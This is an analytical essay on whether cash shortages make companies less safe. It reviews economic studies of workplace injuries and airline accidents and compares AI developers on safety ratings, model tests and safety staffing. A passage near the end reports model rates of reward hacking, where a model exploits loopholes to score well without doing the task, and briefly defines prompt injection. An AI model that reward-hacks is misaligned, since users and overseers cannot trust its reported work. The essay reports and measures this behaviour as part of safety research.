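Outside AI, economists can compare the safety of thousands of companies with different amounts of money, because governments require employers and airlines to report accidents. But a rich company may be safer for reasons other than its wealth. For example, competent managers may both earn high profits and keep the machines in good repair.

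Cohn and Wardlaw designed their study of workplace injuries to address this problem. They used data from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey whose participants must log every injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, time off work, restricted duties, a job transfer or treatment beyond first aid. They matched the logs for 2002 to 2009 with the parent companies' accounts, leaving out financial firms and regulated utilities. The sample contained about 43,700 annual records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies, with an average of about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

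### Debt and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw first asked whether injuries at a workplace rose after its owner took on more debt. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so that permanent differences between workplaces, such as a more dangerous product, would not affect the result. They also adjusted for changes that affected a whole industry or state in the same year. This comparison could use only the 7,918 workplaces with records for more than one year.

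When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets (one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ), injuries in the following year were 5.6% higher. That is about two more injuries a year in a workforce of 1,000. Injuries that cost the employee at least a day of work rose by 6.5%, and total injuries rose by 7.7% in industries that rely heavily on buildings and equipment. These effects are modest, but larger than earlier estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries.

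Injuries were correlated with companies' debt in the previous two years but not with their debt in later years. This makes it less likely that the costs of accidents had pushed the companies into debt.

The results for cash itself were weaker. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared companies with each other, those with more cash in reserve or higher cash flow had fewer injuries. Both relationships disappeared in the main analysis, which compared each workplace with itself over time. The first comparison probably reflected other lasting differences between rich and poor companies. Comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI at one point in time could also mistake such differences for an effect of cash.

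### Three outside changes in cash flow

A company's management can also get worse over time, which could raise both its debt and its injury rate. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three natural experiments in which companies gained or lost cash for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. If a new tax law gives money to well-run and badly run companies alike, and injuries fall only at the companies that received it, management quality cannot explain the fall. This reasoning fails if those companies were already becoming safer for some other reason.

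In 2004 the United States let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces whose owners had made profits abroad with similar ones whose owners had not. By contrast, the credit crisis that began in August 2007 made it hard for companies to replace old loans with new ones, so those with a lot of debt due within a year suddenly had to find cash. Few could have foreseen this when they chose when their loans would come due.

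The last test used the price of oil, which rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 and then fell to the $40s in 2009. Oil producers also own workplaces that have nothing to do with oil. A high oil price gives the parent company more money to spend on those workplaces without otherwise changing the work done there.

The table shows changes in injuries relative to the matched comparison group, as a percentage of the average injury rate. The observed changes are calculated from the study's estimates. The last column scales each one up to a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, which is 14.6% of a company's assets.

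| Event | Workplaces affected | Size of the cash change | Observed change in injuries | Scaled-up change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | 949 | Gain of about 4% of assets | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit crisis, 2008 | 575 | Loss of up to about 4.5% of assets | +2.8% | +11.9% as published; about +9% when recalculated |
| Oil price, 2002–2009 | 150 | Gain of about 5.6% of assets when the price rises 2.7-fold | −3.2% | −8.4% |

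The published figure for the credit crisis agrees with an estimate from a supplementary test that matched workplaces within the same industry. It does not follow from the smaller estimate in the study's main results.

In all three tests, injuries changed in the direction we would expect if a shortage of cash makes companies less safe. After the tax holiday and the oil price changes, injuries responded more strongly at companies with more debt. Whether one event affected a company was almost unrelated to whether another did, so Cohn and Wardlaw treat the three tests as independent. A hidden difference between the companies could explain the results only if it produced the same pattern in all three tests.

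Each test also has a weakness. The oil test covers only 19 companies. In the credit crisis test, 59% of the affected workplaces were in consumer industries, compared with 21% of the comparison group, and injury trends in the two groups already differed. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore repeated this test twelve times, matching workplaces on a single characteristic each time. Injuries rose in all twelve versions, and the rise was statistically significant in eleven. The tax holiday result was only weakly significant, and when they matched workplaces within the same industry, it was not significant in one of their two statistical models.

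The study also suggests that injuries are expensive for the company. A rise of one standard deviation in the injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value the following year. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company about $99,000, partly because employees demand higher pay for dangerous work, but they warn that this figure depends on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, companies short of cash were giving up precautions that would have paid for themselves. This would fit the model in which scarce cash makes each dollar of safety spending more expensive.

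### Taxes and lenders

Later research found similar effects when companies lost money or came under pressure from lenders. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examines 13 increases and 20 cuts in US state corporate taxes between 2002 and 2011. Injuries rose by 6% in the year after a tax increase. The rise was 9.4% in a comparison of neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which have similar local economies but different state taxes.

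Tax cuts had no similar effect, which suggests that a company that cuts precautions when money is tight may not restore them when it has money again. The prediction that a developer becomes safer when its shortage ends may therefore be wrong. However, injuries did fall after the tax holiday gave companies extra cash. The effect of the tax increases looks large for the money involved. The average increase was 0.8 percentage points, or $800,000 on a taxable profit of $100 million, so something besides a lack of cash may have contributed.

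Lenders can also force a company to save money. Many loans contain covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum net worth, and if a company breaches one, its lender can demand early repayment. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) compared companies that had narrowly breached a covenant with companies that had narrowly met one. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that lenders have gained power over the first. In the year after a breach, health and safety cases rose by 22% and the resulting penalties by 83%. Cases rose only at companies that had no credit rating or a lot of debt.

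Chatterjee and her colleagues counted enforcement actions by the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and described them as accidents. Complaints and routine inspections also lead to enforcement actions, so part of the rise could come from dissatisfied employees reporting more problems. A breach can also lead to job cuts, which leave the remaining employees with more work. Overwork may therefore explain as much of the rise as cuts in safety spending do.

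### Pressure without a shortage

Some companies cut safety even when they are not short of money. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* and Chatterjee and colleagues both report a 2017 finding by Caskey and Ozel that injuries rose at companies that met or only just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. A company about to miss a forecast can meet it by spending less on maintenance or training, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

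Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found in the same year that injuries fell after private-equity firms bought companies. Private-equity firms usually fund such purchases largely with debt that the purchased company must repay, so injuries should have risen if debt were all that mattered. The researchers argued that a company without public shareholders is under less pressure to show good short-term results. By this reasoning, Alphabet and Meta would face a pressure as public companies that privately held OpenAI does not, although OpenAI must still satisfy its investors.

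### Airlines, nuclear plants and trucks

Airline accidents are hard to conceal and have been recorded for decades. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, with its accidents the following year. Airlines with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

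When Rose compared each airline with its own average, the effect became larger. This is strong evidence against the idea that the effect arises because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety. But the effect came mostly from small and medium-sized airlines, and she found no clear relationship at the largest ones. She suggested that large airlines may be less short of cash, or that the regulator may watch them more closely.

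Because accidents are rare, Rose also examined incidents, which are dangerous events that cause no serious injury or damage. The airlines reported 87 incidents per million departures between 1981 and 1986. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while the largest airlines reported more incidents as their profits rose. Careful airlines may report a larger share of what goes wrong, so the largest airlines did not necessarily become more dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer that investigates and publishes its own failures can appear less safe than one that keeps quiet.

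In 1986, Golbe found little relationship between airlines' profits and their safety, probably mainly because her sample was small. When Rose divided her data into ten-year periods, the uncertainty of her estimates doubled and the results became inconclusive, even though higher profits still went with fewer accidents. A study of a few airlines over a few years can easily miss a real effect of this size.

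*Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, by Golbe and Filer, summarises findings from other industries. Feinstein's 1989 study of nuclear plants found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety. He measured financial strength by bond ratings, which change slowly and may not reflect a temporary shortage of cash. Close regulation could also have left the plants little freedom to cut safety. Beard's 1992 study of trucking companies, by contrast, found a significant relationship between finances and safety. Cohn and Wardlaw report that roadside inspectors found fewer violations at companies with a higher stock-market value.

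Accident risk may also be highest when a company is close to its financial target, rather than rising or falling steadily with its finances. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 accidents. The risk of an accident fell as airlines moved further above or below their targets, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). Madsen thinks earlier studies contradicted each other because they looked for a steady rise or fall, as BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports. In both his study and Caskey and Ozel's, the danger was greatest where a small saving could decide whether a company met its target.

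### Violations, injuries and survival

Golbe and Filer's own study shows that results depend heavily on the choice of measure. They examined 5,492 OSHA inspections at 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable companies had fewer serious violations, which agrees with Rose. But companies with more debt also had fewer violations, especially when their profits were low. Cohn and Wardlaw found the opposite for injuries.

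In a simple comparison, Golbe and Filer had also found that profitable companies with more debt had more violations. The relationship mostly reversed once they allowed for differences between plants. They suggest that lenders may watch indebted companies more closely, or that managers may take more care to avoid bankruptcy. Lenders can also check whether a machine meets a legal standard more easily than whether employees are well trained. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company may cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Similarly, an AI developer could publish every document it has promised and still test its models less thoroughly.

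In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) found that organisations with safe workplaces were less likely to survive and lasted for less time. They followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon for 25 years, and counted a business as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*.

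The 56% may partly reflect the fact that a business that lasts longer has more years in which someone can get hurt. The researchers also could not tell why unsafe businesses survived longer. One possible reason is that safety costs more than it saves, in which case being safe would make companies poorer. This is hard to reconcile with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that company values were lower after injuries. However, they studied mostly large companies with published accounts, while the Oregon data also cover small businesses, and a company can survive for a long time without being worth much.

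Pagell and colleagues also found that the organisations most likely to survive gained most from not providing a safe workplace. High claim costs were more dangerous for young, small or growing companies. If the same were true of AI, Alphabet could withstand the consequences of a safety lapse better than a young developer could, and would have less reason to avoid one.

### Whether researchers can identify companies short of cash

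Most of these studies rely on signs of a shortage, such as high debt or a missing credit rating, because nobody can directly observe whether a company would have to cut back without new money. Economists have long argued about how reliable these signs are.

In 1988 Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen proposed looking at how closely a company's investment follows its cash flow. Among US manufacturers, they found that this link was stronger at companies that paid low dividends. They concluded that these companies had trouble raising outside money and could invest only when their own business brought in cash.

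In 1997, Kaplan and Zingales disputed the idea that a company is short of money if its investment closely follows its cash flow. They read the annual reports of 49 low-dividend companies from an earlier study to judge whether each could have invested more. Most could have in most years, and investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies that seemed least short of money. The link is hard to interpret partly because cash flow also rises when business is going well, which is a reason to invest more even for a company that can borrow as much as it likes.

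In 2016, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist used increases in state taxes to test several common measures of financial constraint. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, so a higher tax makes borrowing more attractive, but a company that cannot raise money should be unable to borrow more. Companies that the measures classed as constrained, including those that paid no dividends or had no credit rating, still borrowed more. Some also sold new shares and passed the money on to existing shareholders, which a company desperate for cash would be unlikely to do.

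This criticism weakens the parts of the safety research that depend on such labels. Chatterjee and colleagues used missing credit ratings to identify constrained companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw used small size and low dividends as supporting evidence. The criticism applies less to the tests based on the three cash shocks, because they depend on money that companies actually gained or lost. But these tests do not prove that the companies could not have borrowed. Managers may find it easier to spend money the company already has than to ask a lender for more.

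A shortage is just as hard to identify among AI developers. OpenAI has no major credit rating, but it still raised $122 billion in 2026, so a credit rating would be a poor guide to whether it had to skip a safety test.

### Divisions that depend on a parent's cash

Large companies move money between their divisions, which economists call an internal capital market. In 1997 Lamont studied what happened to the non-oil businesses of oil companies after the price of oil collapsed in the mid-1980s. Those businesses cut their investment compared with others in their industries because their parents had less money to share, even though cheaper oil had not made their own prospects worse. The oil test by Cohn and Wardlaw applies Lamont's idea to safety and suggests that a parent's finances can affect injuries in a division that has little to do with the parent's main business.

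Google DeepMind depends on Alphabet in a similar way, and Meta's AI work depends on its advertising income. A fall in advertising could therefore force cuts in their AI work, even if it were going well. Since the merger, how well SpaceX's other businesses do can also affect xAI.

The comparison with oil companies has limits. A chemical plant may be a low priority for an oil company, while Alphabet treats AI as one of its most important investments and might cut other things first. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in 2026 mainly because it chose to build data centres, not because of an outside shock like the collapse of the oil price. A change in Google's safety record that year would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of cash.

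### What a comparison of five AI developers lacks

Cohn and Wardlaw found small effects using data from thousands of workplaces. A comparison of five AI companies could detect only a much larger effect. Suppose cash-constrained developers had 10% more lapses than cash-rich ones, with the same number of releases in each group. If lapses occurred independently, this difference would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only with roughly 800 lapses in the cash-rich group and 880 in the cash-constrained group. With 20 lapses and 22, it would be indistinguishable from chance.

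The injury studies also relied on a common definition of an injury, a legal duty to record injuries, and a count of the hours employees worked. AI developers decide much of what they test and publish, and they have no agreed equivalent of hours worked. The number of models released is only a rough substitute, because a major new model carries more risk than a small update.

The best of these studies used events that gave companies money or took it away for reasons unrelated to safety. They followed the same workplaces through the event and compared them with similar workplaces it didn't affect. No tax law or credit crisis has divided AI developers into affected and unaffected groups like these. The largest changes in their finances came from their own revenue growth, share sales and spending plans, which may also have changed how much they had to test and how quickly they wanted to release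 it.

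## Safety ratings compared between the two groups

AI developers keep no shared record of injuries, but several research groups ask them all the same questions and grade the answers. The most detailed of these ratings to cover all five developers is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July, and the institute still listed it among its recent projects in early December.

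### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a developer lets outsiders test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that a developer ran on its current flagship model.
- Current harms (9) covers models' results on standard safety tests, along with privacy, serious incidents and military use.
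- Safety frameworks (4) covers the content of the published framework.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

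The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. In April they also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that developers rarely disclose, such as how they test models that only their own employees use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the four governance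 indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

| Company | Original grouping | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Returned survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cash-constrained | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Cash-constrained | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | Yes |
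| Google DeepMind | Cash-rich | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | Cash-rich | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | — | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | — | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | No |
| xAI | Cash-constrained | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | — | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | — | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

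### The original grouping

The cash-rich companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, have an average score of 1.67, while the cash-constrained companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have an average of 1.86. If a shortage of cash made developers less safe, the cash-rich pair should have scored higher. But the difference is small, at about 0.2. One step on the grading scale, from C to C+, is worth 0.3, so the order would have reversed if the reviewers had graded Google DeepMind and Meta one step higher in every domain.

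The scores vary far more within the cash-constrained group than between the groups. Anthropic has the highest score of all nine companies and xAI the third lowest. The 2.01-point gap between them is about ten times the difference between the group averages. Both companies relied on investors' money for years, so most of the gap must come from something other than their source of funding, perhaps from what their founders wanted.

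The ranking doesn't depend on any single domain. Anthropic and OpenAI received grades at least as high as Google DeepMind's in all six domains, and Meta's grades were at least as high as xAI's in all six. In theory, a shortage of cash should most weaken precautions against distant harms, which the existential safety domain comes closest to measuring. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in that domain, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. These grades are all so low that there is little room for a difference to appear, but the cash-rich companies show no advantage.

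A shortage of money also doesn't explain one of the gaps that the reviewers criticised most, the lack of human uplift trials. These controlled experiments measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something harmful, such as planning a biological attack. No company ran one on the flagship model that the reviewers assessed, although Alphabet and Meta could easily have paid for it.

The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025, is a useful check because its grades date from when the original grouping still matched the companies' finances. In that edition, the cash-rich companies averaged 1.59 and the cash-constrained companies averaged 2.05.

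### The permutation test

If money were unrelated to the scores, the label "cash-rich" could just as well have applied to any two of the five companies. The table shows all ten possible pairs, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Pair labelled cash-rich | Average of the pair | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 2.47 | 1.33 | +1.14 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 2.34 | 1.42 | +0.92 |
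| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.15 | 1.54 | +0.60 |
| Anthropic, Meta | 1.99 | 1.65 | +0.34 |
| OpenAI, Meta | 1.80 | 1.77 | +0.03 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta (the real pair) | 1.67 | 1.86 | −0.20 |
| Anthropic, xAI | 1.66 | 1.87 | −0.22 |
| OpenAI, xAI | 1.47 | 2.00 | −0.53 |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 1.33 | 2.09 | −0.76 |
| Meta, xAI | 0.99 | 2.32 | −1.33 |

Six of the ten pairs, including the real one, have an average at least as high as that of Google DeepMind and Meta, so randomly chosen labels would support the prediction at least as well as the real labels 60% of the time. The ratings don't support the opposite conclusion, that scarce cash makes developers safer, either, because nine of the ten pairs produce a difference of at least 0.20 in one direction or the other.

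The two richest companies could take only ten possible pairs of ranks among the five, so no result could have had a probability below 1 in 10 of arising by chance. Researchers usually require less than 1 in 20. The scores are more useful as evidence against a very strong effect. If money were the main influence on a developer's rating, the two richest companies would be unlikely to come third and fourth.

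The group averages depend heavily on xAI's score. The group with xAI has the lower average in nine of the ten divisions, all except the original grouping. Without xAI, the cash-constrained average rises to 2.47, and both remaining companies in that group score higher than either cash-rich company.

### Other ways to group the companies

The sample could also include the other four companies in the index. Alibaba Cloud counts as cash-rich because it belongs to a profitable Chinese e-commerce group. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral count as cash-constrained, the cash-rich average is 1.40 and the cash-constrained average is 1.21, as the theory predicts. But a Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek and paid for its work. If DeepSeek counts as cash-rich instead, the result reverses again, with averages of 1.17 for the cash-rich group and 1.36 for the cash-constrained group.

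The larger sample also adds country as a confounder. None of the four additional companies has published a safety framework, and three of them are Chinese. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect China's regulations. A difference between countries could therefore be mistaken for an effect of money.

The five original companies can also move between groups. xAI, for example, had joined SpaceX four months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. By December 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic belonged in the cash-rich group and OpenAI in the cash-constrained group, while Meta and xAI could have been placed in either. The last four rows of the table cover every possible combination. The last column counts how many ways of assigning the labels, with groups of the same size, would support the prediction at least as well as the assignment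 in that row.

| Companies counted as cash-rich | Cash-rich average | Cash-constrained average | Difference | Assignments at least as favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta | 1.67 | 1.86 | −0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| The same plus Alibaba Cloud, among all nine companies | 1.40 | 1.21 | +0.19 | 30 of 84 |
| The same plus Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, among all nine | 1.17 | 1.36 | −0.19 | 78 of 126 |
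| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.33 | 2.47 | −1.14 | 10 of 10 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic | 2.00 | 1.47 | +0.53 | 3 of 10 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, xAI | 1.66 | 2.28 | −0.62 | 4 of 5 |
| Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | 1.77 | 1.80 | −0.03 | 6 of 10 |
| Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 2.34 | 1.42 | +0.92 | 2 of 10 |

The difference ranges from −1.14 to +0.92, and a single company can change its sign. Someone could use the last row to argue that a shortage of money makes developers less safe, or the fourth to argue the opposite, but neither result is unusual enough to rule out chance.

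The grouping should therefore follow from the companies' finances when they made the decisions that the reviewers graded. Anthropic built up its safety framework and testing methods over several years, and was burning cash for most of that time. A good grade in June 2026 is weak evidence of the effect of the $65 billion it raised in May, because the company had held that money for only a few weeks. For this edition, the original grouping is still the most defensible of the eight, at least for Anthropic. The case for xAI is less clear because it already belonged to SpaceX.

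### What the reviewers could and could not see

The reviewers worked mostly from what the companies had chosen to publish. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume they were true. It also had trouble telling a developer with poor safety practices from one that says little about them.

The survey made this problem worse for xAI, which failed to return it for the first time since the index's first edition. Returning the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators and, if all ten counted equally, could change the overall score by at most 0.07. The missing answers may have lowered xAI's score more. Many of the questions were about whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta supplied other evidence, partly through the survey, while xAI received an F for governance. With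 Meta's D+ in that domain, xAI would have scored roughly 0.2 higher overall.

This bias cannot explain why the prediction failed, because a higher score for xAI would have raised the cash-constrained group's average and moved the result further from the prediction.

Disclosing more can also lower a company's grade. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks before such use. Its first-listed concerns for other developers do not include this delay, since they had disclosed nothing comparable.

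The reviewers knew which company they were grading, so a reviewer who already trusted a developer may have read its documents more generously. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh reviewer pulled a score down. One indicator also records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That measures agreement with a policy at least as much as care in testing.

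The index's biggest limitation for judging the effect of money is that it measures the quality of a developer's practices, while the prediction is about how often those practices fail. Writing a good framework costs little compared with applying it to every model, so a developer short of cash could cut its testing long before its rating fell.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. This comes close to breaking a commitment. Two of the four companies come from each of the original groups, and some of the new policies depend on what competitors do, which suggests that competition was a stronger motive than a lack of cash. xAI's absence from the list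 is not evidence of a stronger commitment, because the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" in the first place.

### Promises to the White House

Other researchers have rated the same companies by stricter rules. In 2023, AI companies began signing eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, they gave a company a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it met the requirement.

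The two cash-constrained companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, met 83.3% and 80.0% of the indicators, an average of 81.7%. The two cash-rich companies, Google and Meta, met 76.7% and 66.7%, an average of 71.7%. Both cash-constrained companies did better than both cash-rich ones, but with four companies this would happen by chance one time in six. xAI is not included because it was not among the 16 companies that signed.

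OpenAI and Anthropic were both clearly burning cash when these scores were given, so there is no doubt about how to classify them. But the two groups' averages differ by only three indicators out of 30. The two people who scored each indicator disagreed in about 24% of cases, or on about seven indicators per company, before the whole team settled on a final score.

Results on individual indicators are also mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to test for every type of risk named in the commitments, and the only ones with agreements to give a US government institute access to their models. They scored 66.7% on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), while Meta scored zero. However, Google met the indicator on giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. That indicator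 is among the most closely related to what a company spends on safety.

Comparing all 16 companies provides a rough check. Ten were large listed companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and six were start-ups that depended on investors. Both groups averaged roughly 53%. Apple, one of the world's richest companies, came last with 13.3%, although it had signed at least ten months later than the others. The comparison is loose because several of the 16 hardly develop advanced models, and some earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound only because they did not generate any.

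### Transparency and safety frameworks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index's third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, from the data they train on to the way customers use their models. Among the five developers compared here, Anthropic came first, followed by Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The cash-rich companies, Google and Meta, ranked second and fourth, and the cash-constrained ones ranked first, third and fifth, so both groups have an average rank of three.

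Participation again affected the scores. The researchers asked companies to write their own transparency reports, and those that did scored considerably higher. Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports, while the researchers compiled the evidence for Anthropic and xAI themselves. This should have favoured the cash-rich pair, but Anthropic still came first.

What a company sells seems to matter more than how much money it has. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives its three highest scores to IBM, an old and profitable corporation, and to Writer and AI21 Labs, two much smaller start-ups. IBM scored 95 points and xAI 14, against an average of 41. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the theory that business customers reward some kinds of responsible conduct, whether or not the seller is short of cash. But transparency is a loose measure of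 safety. Thirty-four of the 100 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as water, and a company can disclose all of that about a dangerous product.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, compared safety frameworks in more depth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian start-up Cohere lowest, at 8%. Both companies relied on investors' money, so dependence on outside funding did not determine a framework's quality. Scores were generally low, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

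These ratings agree partly because they overlap. The Future of Life Institute took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of the evidence that SaferAI had collected. Two researchers worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, which use similar methods. All four ratings also rely heavily on the companies' own documents. Anthropic came first or second among the five developers in each rating. These results show that Anthropic publishes a lot about its safety work, but they are not four independent findings that it is safer.

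### Tests of the models themselves

Another approach is to test how the models behave. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 safety tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of cases. The rate was 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

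The order was different for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in a web page or document the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to a different product line from Argon and Carbon, so its high rate of reward hacking may not be typical of Google's best models.

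OpenAI was the developer most clearly short of cash when Gray Swan published these results, and it had the best score on reward hacking. That counts against the idea that a shortage of cash harms every kind of safety work. But a model that cheats on its tasks or obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is also a worse product. Customers pay for safety work that prevents these failures, so a shortage should have little effect on it.

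## Staff, computing power and research devoted to safety

The theory predicts how much a developer spends on safety, but the ratings mostly measure what it publishes about safety. No two of the five developers publish comparable safety budgets. Outsiders therefore have to estimate spending from the number of safety staff, the computing power those staff can use and the research they produce.

### Safety staff

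In the survey for its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers worked in teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, such as studying how a model reaches its answers or testing it for dangerous abilities. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving a number, and the published answers contain nothing from Google DeepMind on this question. xAI did not return the survey, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

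For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) asked the companies for figures, but they declined. She then had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who do safety work. According to the full column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 34 per 1,000 employees. The estimate does not cover Meta.

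Anthropic is the only company for which Olson gives an individual figure, 119 people working on safety. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the true number because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but gave no figures of their own. Glass.ai probably missed some people, but it also counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults.

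Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. Neither figure appears in the column, and Mentat doesn't say who reported them. If both were right and Glass.ai had counted the same way, about 50 of the 373 would work at Google DeepMind, or 13 per 1,000 of its roughly 4,000 employees. That would be a far smaller share than at OpenAI or Anthropic, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the figures are too uncertain to rely on.

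Even Anthropic's share of safety staff depends on the date of the employee count. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) mentions that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, so it probably had a little over 4,000 employees in March of that year. Google DeepMind had another 4,000, which leaves roughly 3,000 of the four companies' 11,000 employees for Anthropic and xAI together. If all 3,000 worked at Anthropic, it had 40 safety staff per 1,000 employees, and more if some worked at xAI.

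Anthropic then grew quickly. Its prospectus reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These figures imply at least 5,000 employees. If its safety teams had not grown, the same 119 people would amount to at most 24 per 1,000 employees, which is below the four-company average, although the earlier calculation puts Anthropic above it.

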